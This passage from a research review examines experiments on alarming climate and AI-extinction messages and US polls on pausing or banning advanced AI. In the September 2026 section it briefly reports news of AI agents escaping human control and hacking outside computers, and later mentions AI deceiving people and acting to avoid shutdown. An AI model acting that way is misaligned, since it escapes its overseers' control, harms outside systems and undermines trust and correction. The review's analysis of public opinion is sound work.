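| Pluralistic ignorance | Guessed how many of their compatriots see a global emergency, then learned the figure |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming |
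| System justification | Read that climate change threatens their national way of life |
| Binding moral foundations | Read an appeal to national loyalty and saw a picture of the flag |

Only the negative-emotion text resembles an AI extinction warning. It told readers who worry mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". In Scientific American, members of the team give David Wallace-Wells's book *The Uninhabitable Earth* as the archetype of this style. The text presents these terrors as possible, not certain, within a young adult's lifetime, so it is closer to a message about extinction risk than to the claim that everyone will die.

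On average, the catastrophe message did not change belief in climate change or support for climate policy, as members of the research team explain in an article for Resilience. But it increased people's willingness to share a post about eating less meat and dairy by 12.1%, the largest effect of any message on sharing.

The effect of the negative-emotion text on policy support differed between audiences. It appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was very low to moderate (up to 65 on a 100-point scale). Few participants were that doubtful (average belief was about 86). Many more people would doubt a warning about AI extinction, so a message with this pattern of effects could lower average support for a halt. However, Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated participants' prior beliefs from answers given after reading the text, so the backfire is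 less certain than the average effects.

Gentler interventions raised policy support more. Writing to a future child raised it by 2.6%, the most of any intervention, and worked at nearly every level of initial belief. Reading about successful campaigns also raised support among people with modest to high belief, which is some evidence that collective efficacy matters, a factor the health researchers did not study. Belief itself rose most (2.3%) after people read a text that reduced psychological distance by describing actual disasters near their homes. Campaigners against superintelligence have no comparable disasters to describe.

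### Whether alarmed people make an effort

At the end of the experiment, participants could plant up to eight real trees. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. No intervention increased tree planting, and some, including the negative-emotion text, reduced it.

Vlasceanu and colleagues consider whether helplessness reduced planting, because a person who has just read about planetary catastrophe may see no point in planting a tree. They also consider whether people got tired of the survey, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. Half of all participants planted the maximum number of trees, so no message could have raised their score.

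Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave 3,055 people from six of the countries a further task after the same eleven interventions. In each round, a participant could rest and earn a small donation for charity, or click boxes rapidly and earn a bigger one. Both options took ten seconds, so participants could not save time by resting. Half of the rounds benefited a climate charity and half a food charity. People who had read *Great Expectations* worked harder for the food charity. The negative-emotion text increased work for the climate charity, relative to the food charity, by about 3%, which removed this preference.

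The helplessness explanation now looks weaker, but the new result offers only weak support for alarming messages. It barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.036) in a study that tested eleven interventions without correcting for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the researchers' second measure, a mathematical estimate of each person's motivation. The comparison is also relative, so a person who worked less for the food charity would appear more motivated to help the climate.

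In another experiment, people could categorize pictures for an environmental cause. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* reports that "doom-and-gloom" arguments about the consequences of inaction did not get more people to take part than neutral information did. In the pooled data, slightly fewer people took part when given these arguments. Together, these results suggest that alarming climate messages have almost no effect on effort.

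The same is true of most other messages that researchers have tried. In the main part of Voelkel's study, 13,544 Americans received the ten most-cited climate messages or a comparison text. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written for some parents as if by their own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. This is discouraging for campaigners who expect the words "your children included" to win support for a ban on AI development.

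### Feeling manipulated

Sceptics who turn against climate policy after reading an alarming text may be showing reactance, which is resistance to perceived pressure. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, asked 521 British adults to rate how manipulative they found eight climate headlines, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among participants who had not been warned about manipulation, ordinary headlines averaged 3.3 and doom headlines 4.4. Right-leaning participants rated the doom headlines 4.8 on average and left-leaning ones 4.0, so even people sympathetic to the cause found them somewhat manipulative.

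People who found the doom headlines more manipulative also intended to do less to cut their own emissions. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that communicators should reconsider doom messages. They cite an earlier study by Chan and Lin in which overstating the threat increased reactance and lowered climate intentions among Republicans.

Their data do not show that the headlines lowered anyone's intentions. Everyone saw both kinds of headline, and people who dislike climate campaigns may both rate the headlines as manipulative and plan to do little. The other half of the experiment is a better test. The researchers showed a second group a short video about emotional manipulation in the news, with examples such as "climate apocalypse" in place of "climate crisis". The video raised the manipulation score of the doom headlines by almost a point. If feeling manipulated reduced intentions as strongly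 as the correlation suggests, intentions should have fallen by about 0.12 on the five-point scale. They were 0.04 higher, and given the spread of the answers, a true fall of 0.12 is unlikely.

The video did lead people to dislike and flag the doom headlines more often, and to share them less, in a simulated social media feed. Commentators who call AI extinction warnings a sales pitch teach their readers a similar lesson. If it has the same effect, it would limit the spread of the warnings more than it would change the plans of people who see them.

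### "It is too late"

Very few experiments have measured what people do after being told that action is useless. In *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017) varied whether a text about climate change said that one person's actions make a difference. People who read that their actions made no real difference were less inclined to see saving energy as a moral matter and less willing to do it. In a further experiment, people who read this message reported using more energy a week later.

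That text cast doubt on whether the reader's own contribution would matter, but it did not say that the catastrophe was unavoidable. The result therefore applies more to people who believe a treaty would work but doubt that one letter would help than to people who think extinction is certain.

An experiment from early in the Covid-19 pandemic came closer to testing the effect of inevitability. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared a fatalistic message, an optimistic message and no message among about 850 participants. The optimistic message slightly increased people's intentions to support measures against the virus (*d* = 0.21), while the fatalistic message made no difference (*d* = 0.00). Participants who were already more fatalistic supported the measures much less (*r* = −0.78), but this correlation does not show which attitude came first. It is also so strong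 that the two sets of questions may partly have measured the same thing. A single fatalistic message seems not to have created the resignation that goes with low support.

Surveys do find some people who are resigned to climate change. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* (2026) sorted people in England aged 50 and over into five groups by their views on climate risk. It classified 11.1% as "risk-aware but fatalistic", almost twice as many as the 5.8% who dismissed the risk. About 62% were engaged or highly engaged, so most of those who accepted the danger had not given up. The survey does not show whether too many warnings had made the fatalistic group give up or whether they had always been pessimistic about politics.

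Online comments give a gloomier impression. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* (2025) classified 29% of user responses in Spanish-language digital media as catastrophic thinking or fatalism. People who post about climate anxiety are not typical of the public, and many of the posts in this category came from young activists. Some people who write that everything is collapsing evidently keep campaigning, which counts against Stuart's argument that doomism produces despair that undermines action.

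Experiments on severity have given clearer results. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Geiger, 2024) reports on an experiment with 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. Adding the crisis statement made the message neither more nor less effective. The negative-emotion text also had no effect on average, which suggests that making a climate message more severe gains little support and, except perhaps among doubters, loses little.

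None of these experiments tested the effect of certainty by keeping the remedy the same and changing "could happen" to "will happen unless we act". The closest wording is in the 63-country experiment, in the text about the reader's future self. It begins "If no changes are made", describes super hurricanes and extreme shortages of food and water, and then asks readers what they would want their present self to do. It increased support for climate policy among people who already had some belief in climate change. The letter-writing may have caused the increase, and super hurricanes are much less severe than extinction, but the result gives no sign that a conditional prediction of disaster makes people give up.

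The evidence against unconditional predictions is weaker than their critics suggest, because the only fatalistic message in this group of experiments had no effect in either direction. *Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a large experiment now testing whether telling people that human psychology makes climate inaction inevitable becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same question applies when campaigners against superintelligence say that companies and governments will race to build it unless something forces them to stop.

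## Opinion polls on AI extinction, a pause and a ban

In one poll, 17% of Americans see AI as a near-certain threat to humanity, and in another, 76% see it as a possible one. Support for a ban varies even more, sometimes among the same people in the same survey. These differences usually come from how the questions are worded, and they allow both campaigners for a halt and their opponents to cite real polls.

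Pollsters usually ask whether AI could end humanity or whether the government should restrict it. They rarely ask about the full extinction-by-default narrative, which is that everyone will die unless governments stop AI. The results still show how many people already accept parts of that narrative, and so how much persuading campaigners have left to do.

### The warnings of September 2026

Several of the most useful polls date from the second half of September 2026, after a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. Common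 Dreams reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and said many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

Other researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave an estimate of more than 10%, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many people in the field thought their own work might kill the human race. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei then called on the top American AI companies to slow down together, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the call. News outlets also reported that AI agents had escaped human control and hacked into outside computers. President Trump played down the danger.

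That month, the public heard insiders warn strongly that AI could kill everyone, perhaps within a decade. The speakers' jobs probably gave the warnings more weight than a campaign group's leaflet would have carried. The September polls therefore reflect public opinion just after insiders had said that AI could cause extinction, not that it would.

### Possible, worrying or likely

Polls get the highest figures when they ask about the possibility of extinction. In 2023, 76% of American voters polled said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 70% agreed with a sentence nearly identical to the Center for AI Safety's statement. A respondent could agree with both while believing the chance of extinction is one in a thousand.

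Questions about worry produce lower and less stable figures. In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 2026, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The difference between the two totals, 46% and 73%, may not reflect a rise in concern, because a system that "could potentially threaten" survival is much easier to imagine than one that "will cause the end" of the species, and the two organisations recruit respondents differently.

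"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A respondent may mean that extinction seems likely, or only that it would be terrible if it happened. The word doesn't imply much fear, either. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". Landymore's headline about terrified Americans refers to a later poll, taken after the September warnings, but respondents to that poll were asked to judge a risk, not to say how they felt about it.

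The London firm Public First conducted that poll for Politico on 13–15 September with 2,064 adults. It is the best of the September group for judging how likely people think extinction is. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, a total of 63% at moderate or above. Landymore reports that another 22% saw very little risk or none.

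The 63% is hard to interpret because the question gave no numbers. One respondent might call a 10% chance of human extinction moderate, and another might call it enormous. The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and only 27% said it was (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The September warnings, which came between the two polls, may explain some of the gap, but "likely" also implies a much higher probability than "moderate risk".

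Only the 17% who chose "almost certain" come near MIRI's estimate. Landymore calls them fatalistic, but their answers don't establish that. The question did not mention a halt, so this group could include both people who think nothing can prevent extinction and people who think a treaty could. Some may also have meant the far weaker claim that there is almost certainly *a risk* of extinction.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to restrict advanced AI. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The question is conditional, like the extinction message, but "significant harm" is far short of extinction, and "proper safeguards" suggests a remedy that MIRI says nobody has.

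Most of these questions also give no time frame. A person can think AI will probably end humanity in 500 years and feel no urgency. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults that April and avoided this problem by asking separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50 years.

Many people who worry about AI are thinking about human misuse, which is not the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. People worried about misuse may favour policing users or setting rules for companies, while an AI that resists control is a reason not to build it at all. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

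### Slow down, pause or ban

Some of the organisations that publish polls about a ban want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 and printed the questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026). The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested the Sanders and Casar proposal on more than 1,300 likely voters, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the result. Quinnipiac and the news organisations have less at stake. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because the result depends largely on which answer options the poll offers.

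| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
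| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
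| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace, including stop and slow down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 30% never |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same temporary ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

The AI Policy Institute's figures are the most instructive because they come from one sample. Under the ban it described, "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence would be made illegal" until research had proved such systems safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was therefore 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails. The institute similarly found that support for a local ban on data centres fell from 57% to 38%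 when the alternative included rules.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that support for the ban reflects a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a wish to prohibit it. That seems right but incomplete, because the guardrails option was very attractive. It required companies to prevent their models from helping to make bioweapons "and from evading human control". MIRI does not believe that companies can do this, but anyone who does has little reason to want a ban as well. The 66% shows that people prefer a working safeguard to a ban, but not what they would choose if they thought the safeguard would fail.

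The same voters agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Taken literally, this is a conditional ban on superintelligence. At least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with this statement and preferred guardrails to the broader ban. The two answers are compatible because the broader ban would have stopped every improvement on today's systems, including those that fall well short of human ability. The format also matters, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements and this one came without a counterargument.

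Adding a milder option has a similar effect to adding guardrails. Politico's respondents could choose only between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose to slow down, and 47% did, while 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News summarized its own results as a wish to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continued development would evidently accept a slowdown. A campaigner could truthfully say that 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, but MIRI rejects compromises such as slowing down.

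Support is higher still when the question contains no restriction. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents can endorse care without giving up anything specific, and some executives of AI companies would probably give the same answer. By contrast, 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is stronger evidence of support for restrictions, because the question named both a requirement and the slowdown it might cause.

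The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. The 68% in favour therefore does not measure support for either policy alone. Support for the combined proposal was fairly even across parties, at 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that this majority would shrink if voters could choose a milder proposal instead. Politicians usually face such a choice, because a bill to ban superintelligence competes with bills that would only regulate it.

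Bryson Gillette asked people to rate several approaches separately, so they could support more than one. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both. Someone who believed that only a halt could prevent extinction would hardly be satisfied with slow development. Many respondents seem to have used both questions to express the same general wish for caution.

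Before answering, these respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI. According to the description, such systems might outmaneuver human organisations, many researchers expected a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI, possibly within weeks, and critics warned of extreme risks. It mentioned enormous benefits as well. The result shows what people think after a short and fairly dramatic briefing, and no comparison group answered without one.

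Even so, only 30% said that nobody should *ever* develop superhuman AI. Another 34% wanted developers to confirm first that they could control it and make it safe. Of all the polls' questions, this one is probably the closest to the demand for a superintelligence ban, and the split is more informative than the combined figure of 64%. MIRI thinks a ban might have to last for generations but does not call for a permanent one, so some of the second group could support its policy if they shared its pessimism about safety research.

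The survey also asked whether potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent said it was, and 65% said the same of the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. Surprisingly, 23% called extinction a bad reason. Some of them may have thought the risk too small to matter, but others may have meant only that extinction would be bad.

Two polls from 2023 show how much wording can matter even when the policy is roughly the same. YouGov told people that technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69% supported the pause. Rethink Priorities ran a similar poll with different wording later that April and found 51% support. The letter probably worked as an endorsement, since few people in early 2023 had a settled view of AI and many could adopt the experts' view. The samples also differed,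 so wording may not account for all 18 points. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat any single figure as the level of public support for a pause.

None of these questions measured support for the worldwide agreement that MIRI considers essential. The AI Policy Institute came closest with a question about working with other countries on shared safety standards. The question compared these to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and included the objection that China might carry on without restrictions. Fifty-five percent were in favour and 26% against, a smaller majority than for most of the domestic measures in the survey. Shared standards are also a much weaker commitment than a treaty that prohibits superintelligence everywhere.

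### How AI ranks among other issues

People can support a ban in a poll without considering AI a top issue. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-seven percent called extinction from AI likely, but about nine in ten of them (25% of all respondents) did not put AI in their top two.

Just 2% of the sample, or about 60 people, both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. Since 6% gave AI priority, roughly 4% must have done so without thinking extinction likely. Most voters who prioritise AI thus seem to do so for other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres. About 7% of those who called extinction likely put AI in their top two, against about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both numbers approximate, but expecting extinction evidently made very little difference to how people ranked AI.

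The headline on Jain's article says these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. A voter limited to two issues might rank AI third. The question about extinction also apparently set no deadline, and people can reasonably give a distant catastrophe lower priority. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little indication of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. As evidence, The Argument's team notes that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

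This is discouraging for advocates of the extinction-by-default narrative because, by their own account, nobody will see human extinction begin in time to change their vote. An accident that fell short of extinction could make the danger seem real, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters care more about the issue. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become more important as a political issue, but they were predicting politics in general, not saying they would vote differently. Both polls preceded Coxon's resignation, so neither can show whether the warnings made AI a higher priority for voters.

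In YouGov's April 2023 polling, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. A list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. Researchers in Britain instead asked people to name, without prompting, three likely causes of extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters, while climate change came up in 58% of answers and nuclear weapons in 42%.

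The British result is also useful because nearly all polls that ask about AI and extinction are American. A worldwide halt would need support, or at least acceptance, in many countries. American opinion is a poor guide to what people in China think of the danger, and China's participation is the usual sticking point in arguments about a treaty.

More Americans worry about nearer harms than about extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov poll about technology in general, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on personal privacy. Campaigners who warn about these present harms therefore start with about twice as many people already concerned.

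### Whether opinion has changed

Comparing polls that asked different questions at different times can suggest a trend in either direction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in an AP-NORC poll on 24–28 September 2026, shortly after the warnings. That suggests a rise from the 57% that Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March, but a fall from the 71% that YouGov (2026) found in May. All three organisations worded their questions differently and recruited respondents in different ways, so neither comparison is much evidence that opinion changed.

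Repeated identical questions are a better guide, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov's question about the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs).

The Center for AI Safety published its statement between the first two readings. If that widely reported warning about extinction raised concern, the effect had disappeared by November or something else had cancelled it out. Chance could explain a fall of three points, but not the drop of ten points over the whole period, which came while AI systems were improving quickly. People may have found AI less threatening as it became more familiar, or they may have heard about extinction less often.

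Quinnipiac has the most useful before-and-after comparison for September 2026, because it has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September, after the warnings, the figure was 53%. The large rise therefore came before Coxon resigned, and no further rise followed the warnings. This is only indirect evidence about fear of extinction, since that fear can grow without changing people's views of how AI affects their daily lives.

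Other repeated questions also show attitudes becoming less favorable before September. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell especially sharply among younger adults.

The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar proposal is also very unlikely to be a reaction to Coxon's resignation. Data for Progress published the poll the day after he resigned, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before voters had heard of him.

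Even a clear rise after September would not prove that warnings of extinction had caused it. In the same weeks, Americans heard about a bill in Congress, hacking by AI agents and a call for a slowdown from the head of a leading AI company. They had also been using AI more. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who used it to research topics they were curious about grew from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, almost exactly the period in which expectations of harm rose.

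In two polls, people who knew more about AI took the risk of extinction more seriously. In YouGov's late-2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of the whole sample. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Learning about AI may make people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about it. The quiz also gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which respondents are likely to have learned from warnings about AI risk.

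The warnings may also have persuaded some people and put off others. Politico found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought such statements were marketing, as Serazio argues. The pollsters did not interview the same people before and after Coxon's resignation, so their results cannot show whether the warnings won over the first group and put off the second.

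## Experiments that expose people to arguments that AI could end humanity

Since 2016, political scientists, students, bloggers and campaigners have tested how arguments that AI could end humanity affect people's views. On average, participants became somewhat more worried. Few researchers asked whether participants also wanted to halt AI development, and apparently only one followed up with participants weeks later.

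Nearly all the texts presented the extinction-risk message or a milder one. The exception is a talk at Harvard in March 2026, in which Soares presented the extinction-by-default narrative he co-authored.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

The largest and most careful study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, preregistered all three by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. This makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

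Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer researchers' surveys, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content.

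Everyone then rated whether AI could cause a given problem (capability), how likely the problem was within ten years, and how big its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings on average. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance.

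| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
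| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of ending humanity, and the result appeared again in a second sample. The change was small, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point on the five-point scale, which raises the average by 0.25. The same people's ratings on the ten-point scale rose only about half as much in proportion, and that rise was not statistically significant after the correction.

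The capability question also combines two different beliefs. Participants said how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but someone can believe that AI could wipe out humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1, so they later asked about likelihood and impact separately.

In Study 3, respondents considered AI less capable of causing existential catastrophe than present harms, and thought the catastrophe less likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone picturing everyone dying would presumably rate that impact far above the impact of biased software, so many respondents may have had something vaguer in mind, or may have rated everything that sounded bad as high-impact.

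### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the common complaint that warnings about extinction distract from the harms AI does now. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment that disputes the editorial, also quotes a *Washington Post* piece in which critics accused people worried about extinction of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others. The complaint could mean that a person who worries about extinction worries less about bias and lost jobs, or that governments and funders spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem. An experiment with headlines can test only the first.

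Most of the results in the table count against that claim. In Study 1, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. Only the −0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051). A biased hiring program may have seemed less serious to participants when compared with the end of humanity. But Study 3, which was larger, found a slight rise. Its published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans, since Britons took part only in Study 2.

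In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* make people less alert to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, quotes her blunter announcement that people prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". The blogger found the phrase obnoxious but argued that it makes the finding more believable, since any bias would have pushed Hoes towards the opposite conclusion.

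It is harder to settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the distraction argument premise by premise and judged it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown while talk of extinction spread. This is reasonable evidence that interest in present harms did not collapse, but weaker evidence against distraction. Far more people were using AI by then, so attention to its everyday problems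 would have grown anyway, and perhaps faster without the talk of extinction.

### Fear, hope and support for a pause

Hoes and Gilardi also asked survey respondents about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk. In 2023, a University of Oxford student ran an experiment for a master's dissertation and asked participants about both beliefs and policy.

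She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors used them or because they got out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers. The hope article emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

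The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fear article's readers rated the existential risk from AI at 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and only a third as many rated it at 1. Critics of doom messages were right that a frightening text loses some credibility with readers, but in this case the fear raised perceived risk by more than the lost credibility reduced it.

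The articles' effect on policy support depended on the policy. All three increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Belief that regulation would work and the hope article's greater credibility helped explain its result. This fits the health experiments, in which fear appeals were more effective when they came with a statement that the remedy works.

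The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Support rose with readers' fear and fell with their hope. Hopeful readers may have thought that ordinary safety work would be enough, much as most of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred guardrails to a ban. If so, campaigners for a halt, unlike campaigners for regulation, have a reason to leave out encouraging news. The pause question came with a summary of opposing views, so the people who supported the pause had heard more than one side.

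Both the fear and the hope articles also made people more inclined to look for information about AI risks and to start conversations about them in the next six months. These effects were fairly small, and the questions measured intentions, not behavior.

The student assigned the articles at random, but her account of how fear, credibility and perceived efficacy influenced readers rests on correlations, and people who already favoured a pause may have been easier to frighten. She wrote only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts, such as a striking example, could explain the results. She acknowledges that this was her first study of its kind, that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that she had trouble choosing among statistical methods. The articles also differed from the extinction-by-default narrative because they presented catastrophe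 as a possibility and gave misuse as one of its two causes.

Two randomized experiments tested ways to increase support for international cooperation on advanced AI among a total of 79 Americans. One asked participants to consider whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence. The other asked them to imagine being a US president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither noticeably changed attitudes to cooperation. However, support for a joint international project already averaged about 6 out of 7, which left little room for an increase, and with about 40 people in each experiment, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Conservatives and liberals supported cooperation about equally, but 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the strike in the war scenario, which suggests that people can favour cooperation in principle and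 still choose force when a rival gets ahead.

### Stories about one victim

Another experiment, run for an honours thesis, varied how vivid a warning was. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

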